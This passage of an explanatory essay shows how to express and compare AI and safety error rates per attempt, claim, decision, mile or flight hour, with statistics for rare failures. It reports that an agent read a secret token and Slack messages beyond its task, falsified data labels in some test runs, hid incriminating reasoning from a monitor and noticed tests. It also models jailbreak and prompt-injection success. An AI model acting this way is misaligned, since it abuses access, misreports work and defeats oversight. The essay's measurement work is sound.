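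An operator facing an attacker who keeps trying needs the rate per scenario, with k set to the number of tries the attacker can make. If the attacker can also switch methods, the rate per behavior under any method is more informative. OpenAI similarly counts a model as successful in its multi-turn jailbreak test only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. For Opus 5 in computer use, the 0.54% matters less to such an operator than knowing which scenario Shade breached, because the operator may be able to withhold the access that made the breach possible.

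An operator who blocks accounts after five suspicious requests should look at the attack success rate within five attempts. By that measure, TAP is the greater threat in He and colleagues' test on Llama, although BoN succeeds slightly more often within 100 attempts.

Detection is rarely that exact. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account blocked with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is

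p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 1%, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked if the operator catches one failed attempt in ten, and a 2% chance if it catches half. With 392 unhindered tries, the same attacker would have a 98% chance. So even mediocre detection can matter more than a large improvement in the model, as long as the attacker can't open another account. With prompt injection there may be no account to block, because the hidden text arrives through a web page or email that a legitimate user asked the agent to read.

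## Errors per decision and rare failures in use

Most of what a model writes has no direct consequences. An agent repairing a program may read 40 files and run 20 searches before it deletes a database table. If it misreads a file and then opens it again, the error rate per step goes up but nobody is worse off. If it deletes the wrong table, one bad step out of 61 determines the outcome. The deletion is the decision that matters, and the other 60 steps only lead up to it. The number of responses can also differ from the number of decisions. If a thousand people read a chatbot's answer about a visa rule and ten book a flight because of it, one response has led to ten decisions.

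People who make decisions with a model can also add or remove errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but the gap suggests that a model's response error rate should not be treated as the error rate of the decisions people make with it.

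To get from an error rate to a number of failures, multiply it by the exposure, which is how many units occur in use over a given period:

expected failures = error rate × exposure

The error rate and the volume of use have to be in the same unit. If 0.01% of a company's decisions are wrong and it makes 10,000 a day, it will average one wrong decision a day. Clustering doesn't change this average, but it does change how the errors are spread across days. If errors are independent, about 37% of days have none and 26% have two or more. If they always come ten at a time, about nine days in ten have no errors and about one in ten has ten.

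### Missed cancers, per cancer and per woman

Breast cancer screening involves one main decision per woman: whether to recall her for more tests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial measured the decisions of radiologists using the software and did not directly measure the software's own error rate.

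Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
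| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers as a share of all cancers | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Interval cancers as a share of women screened | 0.155% | 0.176% |

With AI, the miss rate was 25% lower per cancer but 12% lower per woman. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but the drop in interval cancers per woman could easily be due to chance.

The two rates improved by different amounts because the AI group had more known cancers, 420 against 355. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so radiologists using AI probably found some tumors of the kind that stayed undetected for at least two years in the other group. Some of those would have caused illness later, and others might never have. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. If radiologists using AI had found the same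 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, the share found would still have risen to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement per cancer therefore doesn't depend on missing fewer cancers.

According to ecancer, estimates suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, so not every interval cancer reflects a wrong decision.

Counting all wrong decisions together would hide most of the useful information. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly not recalled, which implies nearly 800 false alarms per group. Adding the interval cancers gives an error rate of about 1.65% in each group. A radiologist who recalled nobody would have found no cancers in the AI group but been wrong about only 0.8% of the women, about half the actual error rate. The error rate is much higher among recalls alone. In the trial's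 interim analysis, 2.2% of women screened with AI were recalled and 0.61% turned out to have cancer, so about 72% of recalls were false alarms.

### One turn from a longer session

Developers now publish error rates for ordinary use as well as for difficult tests. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. That is about one turn in 1,800, or 560 a day at a million turns a day.

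OpenAI took conversations representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. The estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so the rate in real use should be lower. OpenAI also warns of biases, sometimes significant, that it found by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies with its real ones. In OpenAI's experience, the method can predict whether a new model will behave far worse than the old one. It is useful for that purpose, but there is little reason to trust the third decimal place in 0.056%.

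The share of affected conversations is larger. If every conversation has ten replies, the share is between 0.056% and 0.56%, by the bounds for claims and responses. If errors were independent, it would be 0.559%, almost exactly the upper bound, because two rare errors would hardly ever fall in the same conversation. But harassment probably clusters, since a user who gets one abusive text may ask for another, so the true share is likely lower.

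At higher error rates, counting unsafe conversations instead of unsafe messages can change how a result sounds. In one set of OpenAI tests, a simulated user talks to the model at length about self-harm and other mental health topics, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that are safe. If 98% were safe and each conversation had ten messages from the model, between 2% and 20% of conversations would contain an unsafe message. The figure would be about 18% if errors were independent. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so neither the message share nor the conversation share would describe ordinary use.

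For coding agents, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a replay of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn, while another model simulated the responses of outside tools. A monitor then rated each turn for misbehavior. It gave serious flags, meaning behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, to 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. The monitor gave minor flags to 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. Counting minor flags instead of serious ones raises Astra's rate by a factor of more than 200 and reduces its improvement over Sol from 53% to 30%.

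The difference in serious flags is too large to be due to chance. It may still be partly an artifact, because the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning and, according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Awareness of being tested may also have distorted the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, but leaving out those tasks slightly increased Astra's advantage, to 57%.

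The denominator counts tasks, but the monitor judged only one turn of each. If a session had 20 turns with the same risk, between 0.063% and 1.25% of sessions would contain a serious flag. That range assumes that the last turn is typical, which it may not be, because people may stop when the job is done or when the agent has just done something alarming. Other models also wrote the earlier turns, so in a full session of its own, Astra might avoid the situations in which it misbehaved here, or create worse ones. The replay is therefore better for comparing two models in identical situations than for predicting how many sessions will go wrong.

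Rates of serious flags can't be compared across cards either. In a similar replay for GPT-5.5, the serious rate was 0.01% for both models tested. OpenAI has since widened the monitor from six categories of misbehavior to 11 and sampled new conversations, so Sol's 0.135% doesn't mean Sol misbehaves 13 times as often as GPT-5.5.

### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives

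p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three in statistics, a hundred runs without a failure exclude failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, and a thousand exclude rates above about 0.3%.

The Astra card gives an example from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The upper bound on the falsification rate with the explanation is 3/20,000, or 0.015% per run.

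At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.015% would mean 150 falsifications a day. The test result is also consistent with none. Apollo would need three million runs without a falsification to lower the upper bound to one a day, and about 1.1 billion to lower it to one a year.

The explanation in the prompt clearly mattered, because at the original rate of 0.17%, Apollo would have expected 34 falsifications in 20,000 runs. The bound therefore applies only to users who explain the harm. Without the explanation, a million daily runs would produce about 1,700 falsifications a day.

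The bound also covers only this scenario. For estimating how many different research tasks would lead Astra to falsify data, the 20,000 runs count as one task without a failure, which can't rule out failure in up to 95% of the others. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra also mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test, so Apollo concludes that low rates of misbehavior here are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The rule of three accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a model behaving differently when it suspects a test.

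### Forecasting failures before they happen

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. Two prompts may both produce a harmless reply on the first try, even though one causes a failure once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

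Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − d × ln(n)

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In practice, this means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Another tenfold increase shrinks it to about −2.67, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

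The forecast probabilities also give the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for independent errors, except that each prompt has its own probability. Jones and colleagues found that the total can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

The tests of the method used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts per substance and several Claude models that are now old. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten.

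Those forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers, a factor of over 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that such errors made little absolute difference, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it before a release, though it can lead a developer to spend effort on risks that never appear.

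Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller test with real replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three powers of ten ahead, and they drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but that would mean using a line fitted to ten points to extrapolate from a thousand prompts across six powers of ten, while users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. They also suggest updating the forecast during a gradual release, which would be a safer way to use the method.

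### Crashes per mile, per ride and per year

The usual measure of exposure for driverless cars is the mile. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
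| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone suffered a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures count crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would understate the human rate by over 40%.

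The definition of a crash matters even more. For *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless-car companies had to file from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the incidents. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents in the sample would raise its rate to about 7.4 per million miles, and its cars would appear to crash 83% more often than people instead of 68% less often.

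Every per-mile comparison assumes that the miles are alike. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside to injure. This lowers the injury rate, but it can hardly explain the whole gap, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries.

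The rule of three applies to the cities where Waymo has had no serious-injury crash. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten such crashes. A fleet with the human crash rate would almost never drive that far without one. In the Atlanta area, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet with the human rate would have none about 15% of the time. Both recorded rates are zero, but only the Los Angeles figure is good evidence of safety. Deaths are rarer still. Over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had no fatal crash and human drivers would have had about 1.1, so a fleet with the human rate would have had none about a third of the time.

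A passenger may care more about the risk per ride. Waymo's safety data don't include the number of rides, but suppose each ride requires five miles with a passenger and three without. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 5.4 per million rides, or one in 185,000. People who drive their own cars the same five miles add no empty miles and would have about 19 injury crashes per million trips. The reduction is then 71% per trip instead of 82% per mile. Compared with human taxis that drive as many empty miles, the reduction per trip would also be 82%, provided taxi drivers crash as often as the average driver. Waymo says no public data exist to check that.

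Crashes per year depend on the size of the fleet. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week and estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At the injury rates in the table, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 140 injury crashes a year, and human drivers would have about 780 over the same distance. If the fleet doubles and drives just as safely, it will have about 280 a year, and news reports of its crashes will become more frequent.

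The number of crashes prevented per year is also based on the assumption that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. With injury crash rates of 0.67 for robotaxis and 3.77 for human drivers, the service reduces injury crashes only if every 100 robotaxi miles replace at least 18 miles of human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service, but crash rates per mile can't confirm it. Waymo's figures don't support its argument that total traffic would have to grow by over 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, because injury crashes would rise from the first mile if all its miles were extra traffic.

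## Choosing and reporting a unit for a deployment decision

A failure rate alone doesn't settle whether a system is worth using. Some failures cost far more than others, and people catch some of them before they do harm. The expected loss accounts for both:

expected loss = exposure × error rate × (1 − share caught) × cost of an uncaught error + cost of checking and correcting

All of these terms have to refer to the same unit, and the way people use the output determines which unit that is.

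Suppose a firm is choosing between two memo-writing assistants, A and B. Either would write 1,000 memos of 25 claims each and save the firm $150 per memo, or $150,000 in total. A makes 250 false claims and reaches the wrong conclusion in 30 memos. B makes 400 false claims but reaches the wrong conclusion in 20 memos.

In one department, a lawyer checks the citation behind every claim, at a cost of $4 per claim. The lawyer catches 95% of false claims. Each one caught costs $20 to correct, and each one missed costs $1,000 on average. A false claim therefore costs an average of $69 beyond the check, and the error unit is the claim.

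In another department, a clerk reads only the memo's conclusion and files the case accordingly. Undoing a wrong conclusion costs $2,000 and false claims elsewhere cost nothing, so the error unit is the conclusion.

In a third department, software pays an invoice whenever the memo recommends payment. A wrong payment costs $40,000, and a wrong refusal costs $500 in delays. Five of A's wrong conclusions and 15 of B's lead to wrong payments, and the rest lead to wrong refusals. The error unit is the decision, and the two kinds of wrong decision need separate counts.

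| Setting | Main errors to count | Errors, A | Errors, B | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer checks every citation | False claims | 250 | 400 | $117,250 | $127,600 |
| Clerk reads only the conclusion | Wrong conclusions | 30 | 20 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Memo triggers a payment | Wrong payments | 5 | 15 | $212,500 | $602,500 |

The firm should choose A for the lawyer and B for the clerk. For payments, A is much better than B, but neither is worth using, because each would lose more than the $150,000 it saves. Both become worth using if someone reviews each recommended payment for $20 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, because the loss then falls to at most $72,500 for A and $142,500 for B.

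The lawyer's choice also depends on memo length, because checking accounts for $100,000 of the loss with either assistant. If B made its 400 false claims in memos of 20 claims instead of 25, its claim error rate would be 2%, twice A's. But its loss would fall to $107,600, less than A's, because the lawyer would have fewer claims to check. If the lawyer rejected any memo with a false claim instead of correcting it, the error unit would be the memo, and B could do better by concentrating its false claims in fewer memos.

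### Targets per demand and per hour

Safety engineers have long set different targets for different patterns of use. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026).

| Level | Less than one demand a year: failures per demand | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
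|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |

For a rarely used function, the rate of hazardous events is the demand rate (how often the function has to act) times the probability that it fails on demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function that fails on 0.5% of demands and faces one demand a year lets through one hazardous event every 200 years on average.

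The two columns nearly agree at one demand a year, the boundary between them. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands is then about 1.1 × 10^−7 failures per hour, close to the lower limit for SIL 2 in the right-hand column.

Far from that boundary, a rate per demand can be very misleading. Suppose a filter on an AI system misses 0.5% of harmful requests. It would fall in the SIL 2 range in the left-hand column. But if it faces 1,000 harmful requests a day, it misses five, or about 0.2 per hour, roughly 20,000 times the loosest limit in the right-hand column. Meeting a numerical limit would not be enough either. Lundteigen explains that each level also brings requirements for hardware, software and working procedures, partly because the failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and rely on uncertain data.

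Aviation sets lower limits on the rates of more severe failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the systems of large airplanes, allows "major" failure conditions, such as a significant reduction in safety margins, about 10^−5 times per flight hour. The limit is about 10^−7 for "hazardous" conditions, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, and 10^−9 for "catastrophic" ones, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane.

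The last figure is a limit per failure condition per flight hour. It is easy to mistake for an accident rate, but the FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. The limit dates from the certification of Concorde, when British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the airplane's systems. That gave a limit of 10^−7 per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each of them 10^−9.

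Even an hourly failure rate can depend on how long flights last, because the FAA normally calculates it by dividing the probability of a failure on an average flight by the length of that flight. Suppose a catastrophic failure can happen only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10^−9 per flight. It meets the limit of 10^−9 per hour if the average flight lasts five hours, but if the average flight lasts one hour, the rate is five times the limit, and the FAA accepts only up to three times as "on the order of" 10^−9.

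### How many nines, and of what?

AI agents have no agreed target of this kind. In *New Paper*, their summary of the Princeton study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest one. They distinguish accuracy, or how often an agent fails, from what they call reliability, or whether its failures are consistent, predictable and limited in harm. They argue that an unpredictable 1% failure rate would still be too high for unsupervised, high-stakes work, where accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern. They don't think agents based on language models are on track for that.

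They give this range as their view and don't derive it, but the expected loss offers a way to test it. Without any checking, an agent is worth using only if

error rate < benefit per task / cost of a failure

A requirement of 99.9% is therefore right when a failure costs 1,000 times what the agent saves per task, and 99.999% is right when it costs 100,000 times as much. For a memo that saves $150, those failures would cost $150,000 and $15 million. The range is plausible for high-stakes work, but far too strict for the clerk, for whom anything above 92.5% would do. (A firm that couldn't survive a $15 million loss would need a margin on top, because an average treats one ruinous loss like many small ones.)

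The range also needs a unit. Rabanser and colleagues measured accuracy per task, so they presumably mean 99.9% of tasks. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, an agent that gets 99.999% of its steps right completes 99.9% of 100-step tasks, so both ends of their range can describe the same agent. In their comparison with aviation, they similarly describe its target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours without saying that this is the limit for each failure condition.

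Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, but progress could still be fast. If agents' hazard were constant and METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length would fall tenfold about once a year. With METR's own curve and GPT-5's slope, the same reduction would take about 15 months. Both figures extrapolate to failure rates that nobody has measured on such tasks, so they show only that fast progress is compatible with each reduction being equally hard.

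A different reply is that the agent doesn't have to reach 99.9% by itself, because checks and retries can correct some of its errors. By the formula for retries with an imperfect check, an agent that gets 99% of tasks right on each attempt reaches 99.9% if the checker accepts one wrong result in ten. Reaching 99.999% would require a checker that accepts only one in 1,000.

Aviation meets its targets in much the same way. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a failure with a probability of 2.5 × 10^−5 per flight is catastrophic only when combined with a hidden failure whose probability is 10^−5. The two occur together on one flight in four billion, although neither part is nearly that reliable alone. The FAA generally doesn't accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however rare that failure is.

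Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA warns that they may not be in practice. There is evidence that AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a model that grades answers by returning probabilities without writing any text, with three language models that reason before they grade. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, at 95%.

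If one checker catches 90% of wrong payments, adding a second, independent checker that is just as good would raise the share to 99%. But if the second checker misses 96% of the wrong payments that the first missed, the two together catch only 90.4%.

These were Jev's most confident errors, though, and an "error" often meant disagreeing with human raters about taste, such as whether a reply was interesting. Models may share fewer mistakes when they check an amount against an invoice. A safeguard that uses different information, such as a bank record or a program's tests, is less likely to fail in the same cases than a second model reading the same memo.

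Human checkers also have limits. The FAA gives credit for a crew's corrective action only if the action takes no exceptional skill and doesn't jeopardize the crew's other safety tasks. By that standard, a firm shouldn't assume that a busy lawyer will catch 95% of the false claims in a set of 25,000 claims. The firm could measure the catch rate by planting known false claims and counting how many the lawyer finds.

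The reply is therefore right that the target should apply to the final decision, after any checks, not to the model's first output. But a firm that relies on this argument has to measure the share of errors its checks catch as carefully as it measures the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies test agents on their own tasks and consider requiring a minimum level of reliability before letting the agents work unattended.

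### How much evidence a test provides

The design effect measures how much information a test loses when claims from the same memo tend to be right or wrong together. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per memo and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same memo. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for 25-claim memos is 5.8, and the 25,000 claims give about as much information as 4,300 independent ones. The 95% margin around a 1% claim error rate is then about 0.3 percentage points, instead of the 0.12 it would be if the claims were independent.

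Miller brought this kind of correction to tests of language models, using a method from the social sciences that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions, then

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the variances are those of the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the margin of error grows.

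Miller's results also suggest what values of ρ to expect. Working backward from the corrected and uncorrected margins gives a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP, a reading test; 0.3 for MGSM, which asks the same math problems in ten languages; and 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading test. If memos fall in that range, 25,000 claims are equivalent to about 1,900 to 7,400 independent ones.

An auditor can save work by checking only some of the claims in each memo. With a ρ of 0.2, checking a memo gives no more information than checking five independent claims, however many of its claims the auditor checks. Checking five random claims in each of 1,000 memos gives nearly two thirds of the information from checking all 25, for a fifth of the work. But the auditor can't tell from that sample how many memos contain an error, so it suits only a firm whose unit is the claim.

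To compare A and B, the firm should have both write memos on the same cases, then look at the difference in their scores on each case. If cases that are hard for A are also hard for B, much of the noise cancels. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference.

The unit can also decide whether a difference between two models is statistically significant. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 75 conversation turns on eight criteria each, giving 600 turn-criterion pairs. Gemini alone agreed with the human raters on 59 pairs, and Jev alone agreed with them on 37. If the pairs were independent and the two models equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 0.032, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When the unit is the turn, Gemini did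 better on 25 and Jev on 17, with 33 ties, and the corresponding probability is 0.28.

Clustering explains only part of this jump. The count by turns also ignores margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Rao and Callison-Burch also resampled whole turns, which accounts for the clustering but keeps the margins. By that method, Gemini's lead of 3.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.3 to 7.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. This is still not significant, but it is much closer to 0.032 than to 0.28.

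Grouping doesn't always weaken a result. On another set of items, GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Jev was not significant when tested by pairs (p = 0.10), but when the researchers resampled whole replies, the interval for the lead ran from 0.3 to 7.7 points, which excludes zero. Several replies belonged to the same conversation, however, and when the researchers resampled the 12 conversations instead, the interval ran from −0.3 to 8.7, which includes zero. Anthropic recommends clustering on whatever unit the researchers drew at random. They drew whole conversations, so the last interval is the right one to use, although any interval from 12 conversations is rough.

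Small samples are a problem even without clustering. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, tend to understate uncertainty dramatically on small, specialized benchmarks. Larger samples have the same problem when errors are rare. If A's five wrong payments came from an audit of 1,000 memos, the usual formula would put its long-run rate between 0.06% and 0.94%, while an exact calculation gives 0.16% to 1.2%.

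Without a reviewer, A is worth using for payments only if fewer than about 0.34% of memos lead to a wrong payment. Both intervals include that figure, so the audit's sample of 1,000 memos was too small to show whether A meets the threshold. The clerk's choice would be just as uncertain, because chance could easily explain a difference between 30 and 20 wrong conclusions.

### What to report

To convert a published error rate into another unit, a reader needs six pieces of information. The table shows what a report on assistant A might include.

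| Information | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 250 claims that the cited source doesn't support | What counted as an error |
| Denominator | 25,000 claims in 1,000 memos | 1% of claims are false |
| Units per response or task | 25 claims in every memo | Between 1% and 25% of memos contain a false claim |
| Clustering | 80 memos with at least one false claim | 8% of memos are faulty, with 3.1 false claims each on average |
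| Severity threshold | 110 of the false claims, in 50 memos, could change the advice | 0.44% of claims and 5% of memos contain a serious error |
| Exclusions | 50 further memos that the grader failed to judge | Between 7.6% and 12.4% of all 1,050 memos are faulty |

Developers often leave out the number of faulty responses or the number of claims per response. Exclusions are also easy to overlook. Rao and Callison-Burch excluded 22 of 250 pairs from one comparison because they lacked a usable verdict from both judges. They point out that this is why the same judge's accuracy on the same items differs between their tables.

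The firm can't tell from the six items how many decisions went wrong, so it has to count those itself or run a trial with the people who will make the decisions.

No reporting standard from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover all six. The MEDAI-LLM-SUMM checklist for medical summaries comes close to covering two, the numerator and the severity of errors. In a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors state whether they give error bars, what variation the bars capture and what assumptions they rely on. An author could answer all of these questions properly without saying whether the percentage refers to claims or responses. Miller's suggested table covers more of the six by listing the number of questions, the number of groups and a clustered margin of error beside every score, but it omits severity and exclusions.

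Publishing the individual judgments would be more useful than any summary. *evalci* (2026), a software library that applies methods like Miller's, takes a table with one row per test item instead of two overall scores. If each row also listed the memo, the case file and the severity of any error, readers could calculate the error rate for any unit they needed. The rows could omit the text, so a firm could share them without revealing a confidential memo. Rao and Callison-Burch released every judge's verdicts, so anyone can recount their results by pair, turn or conversation.
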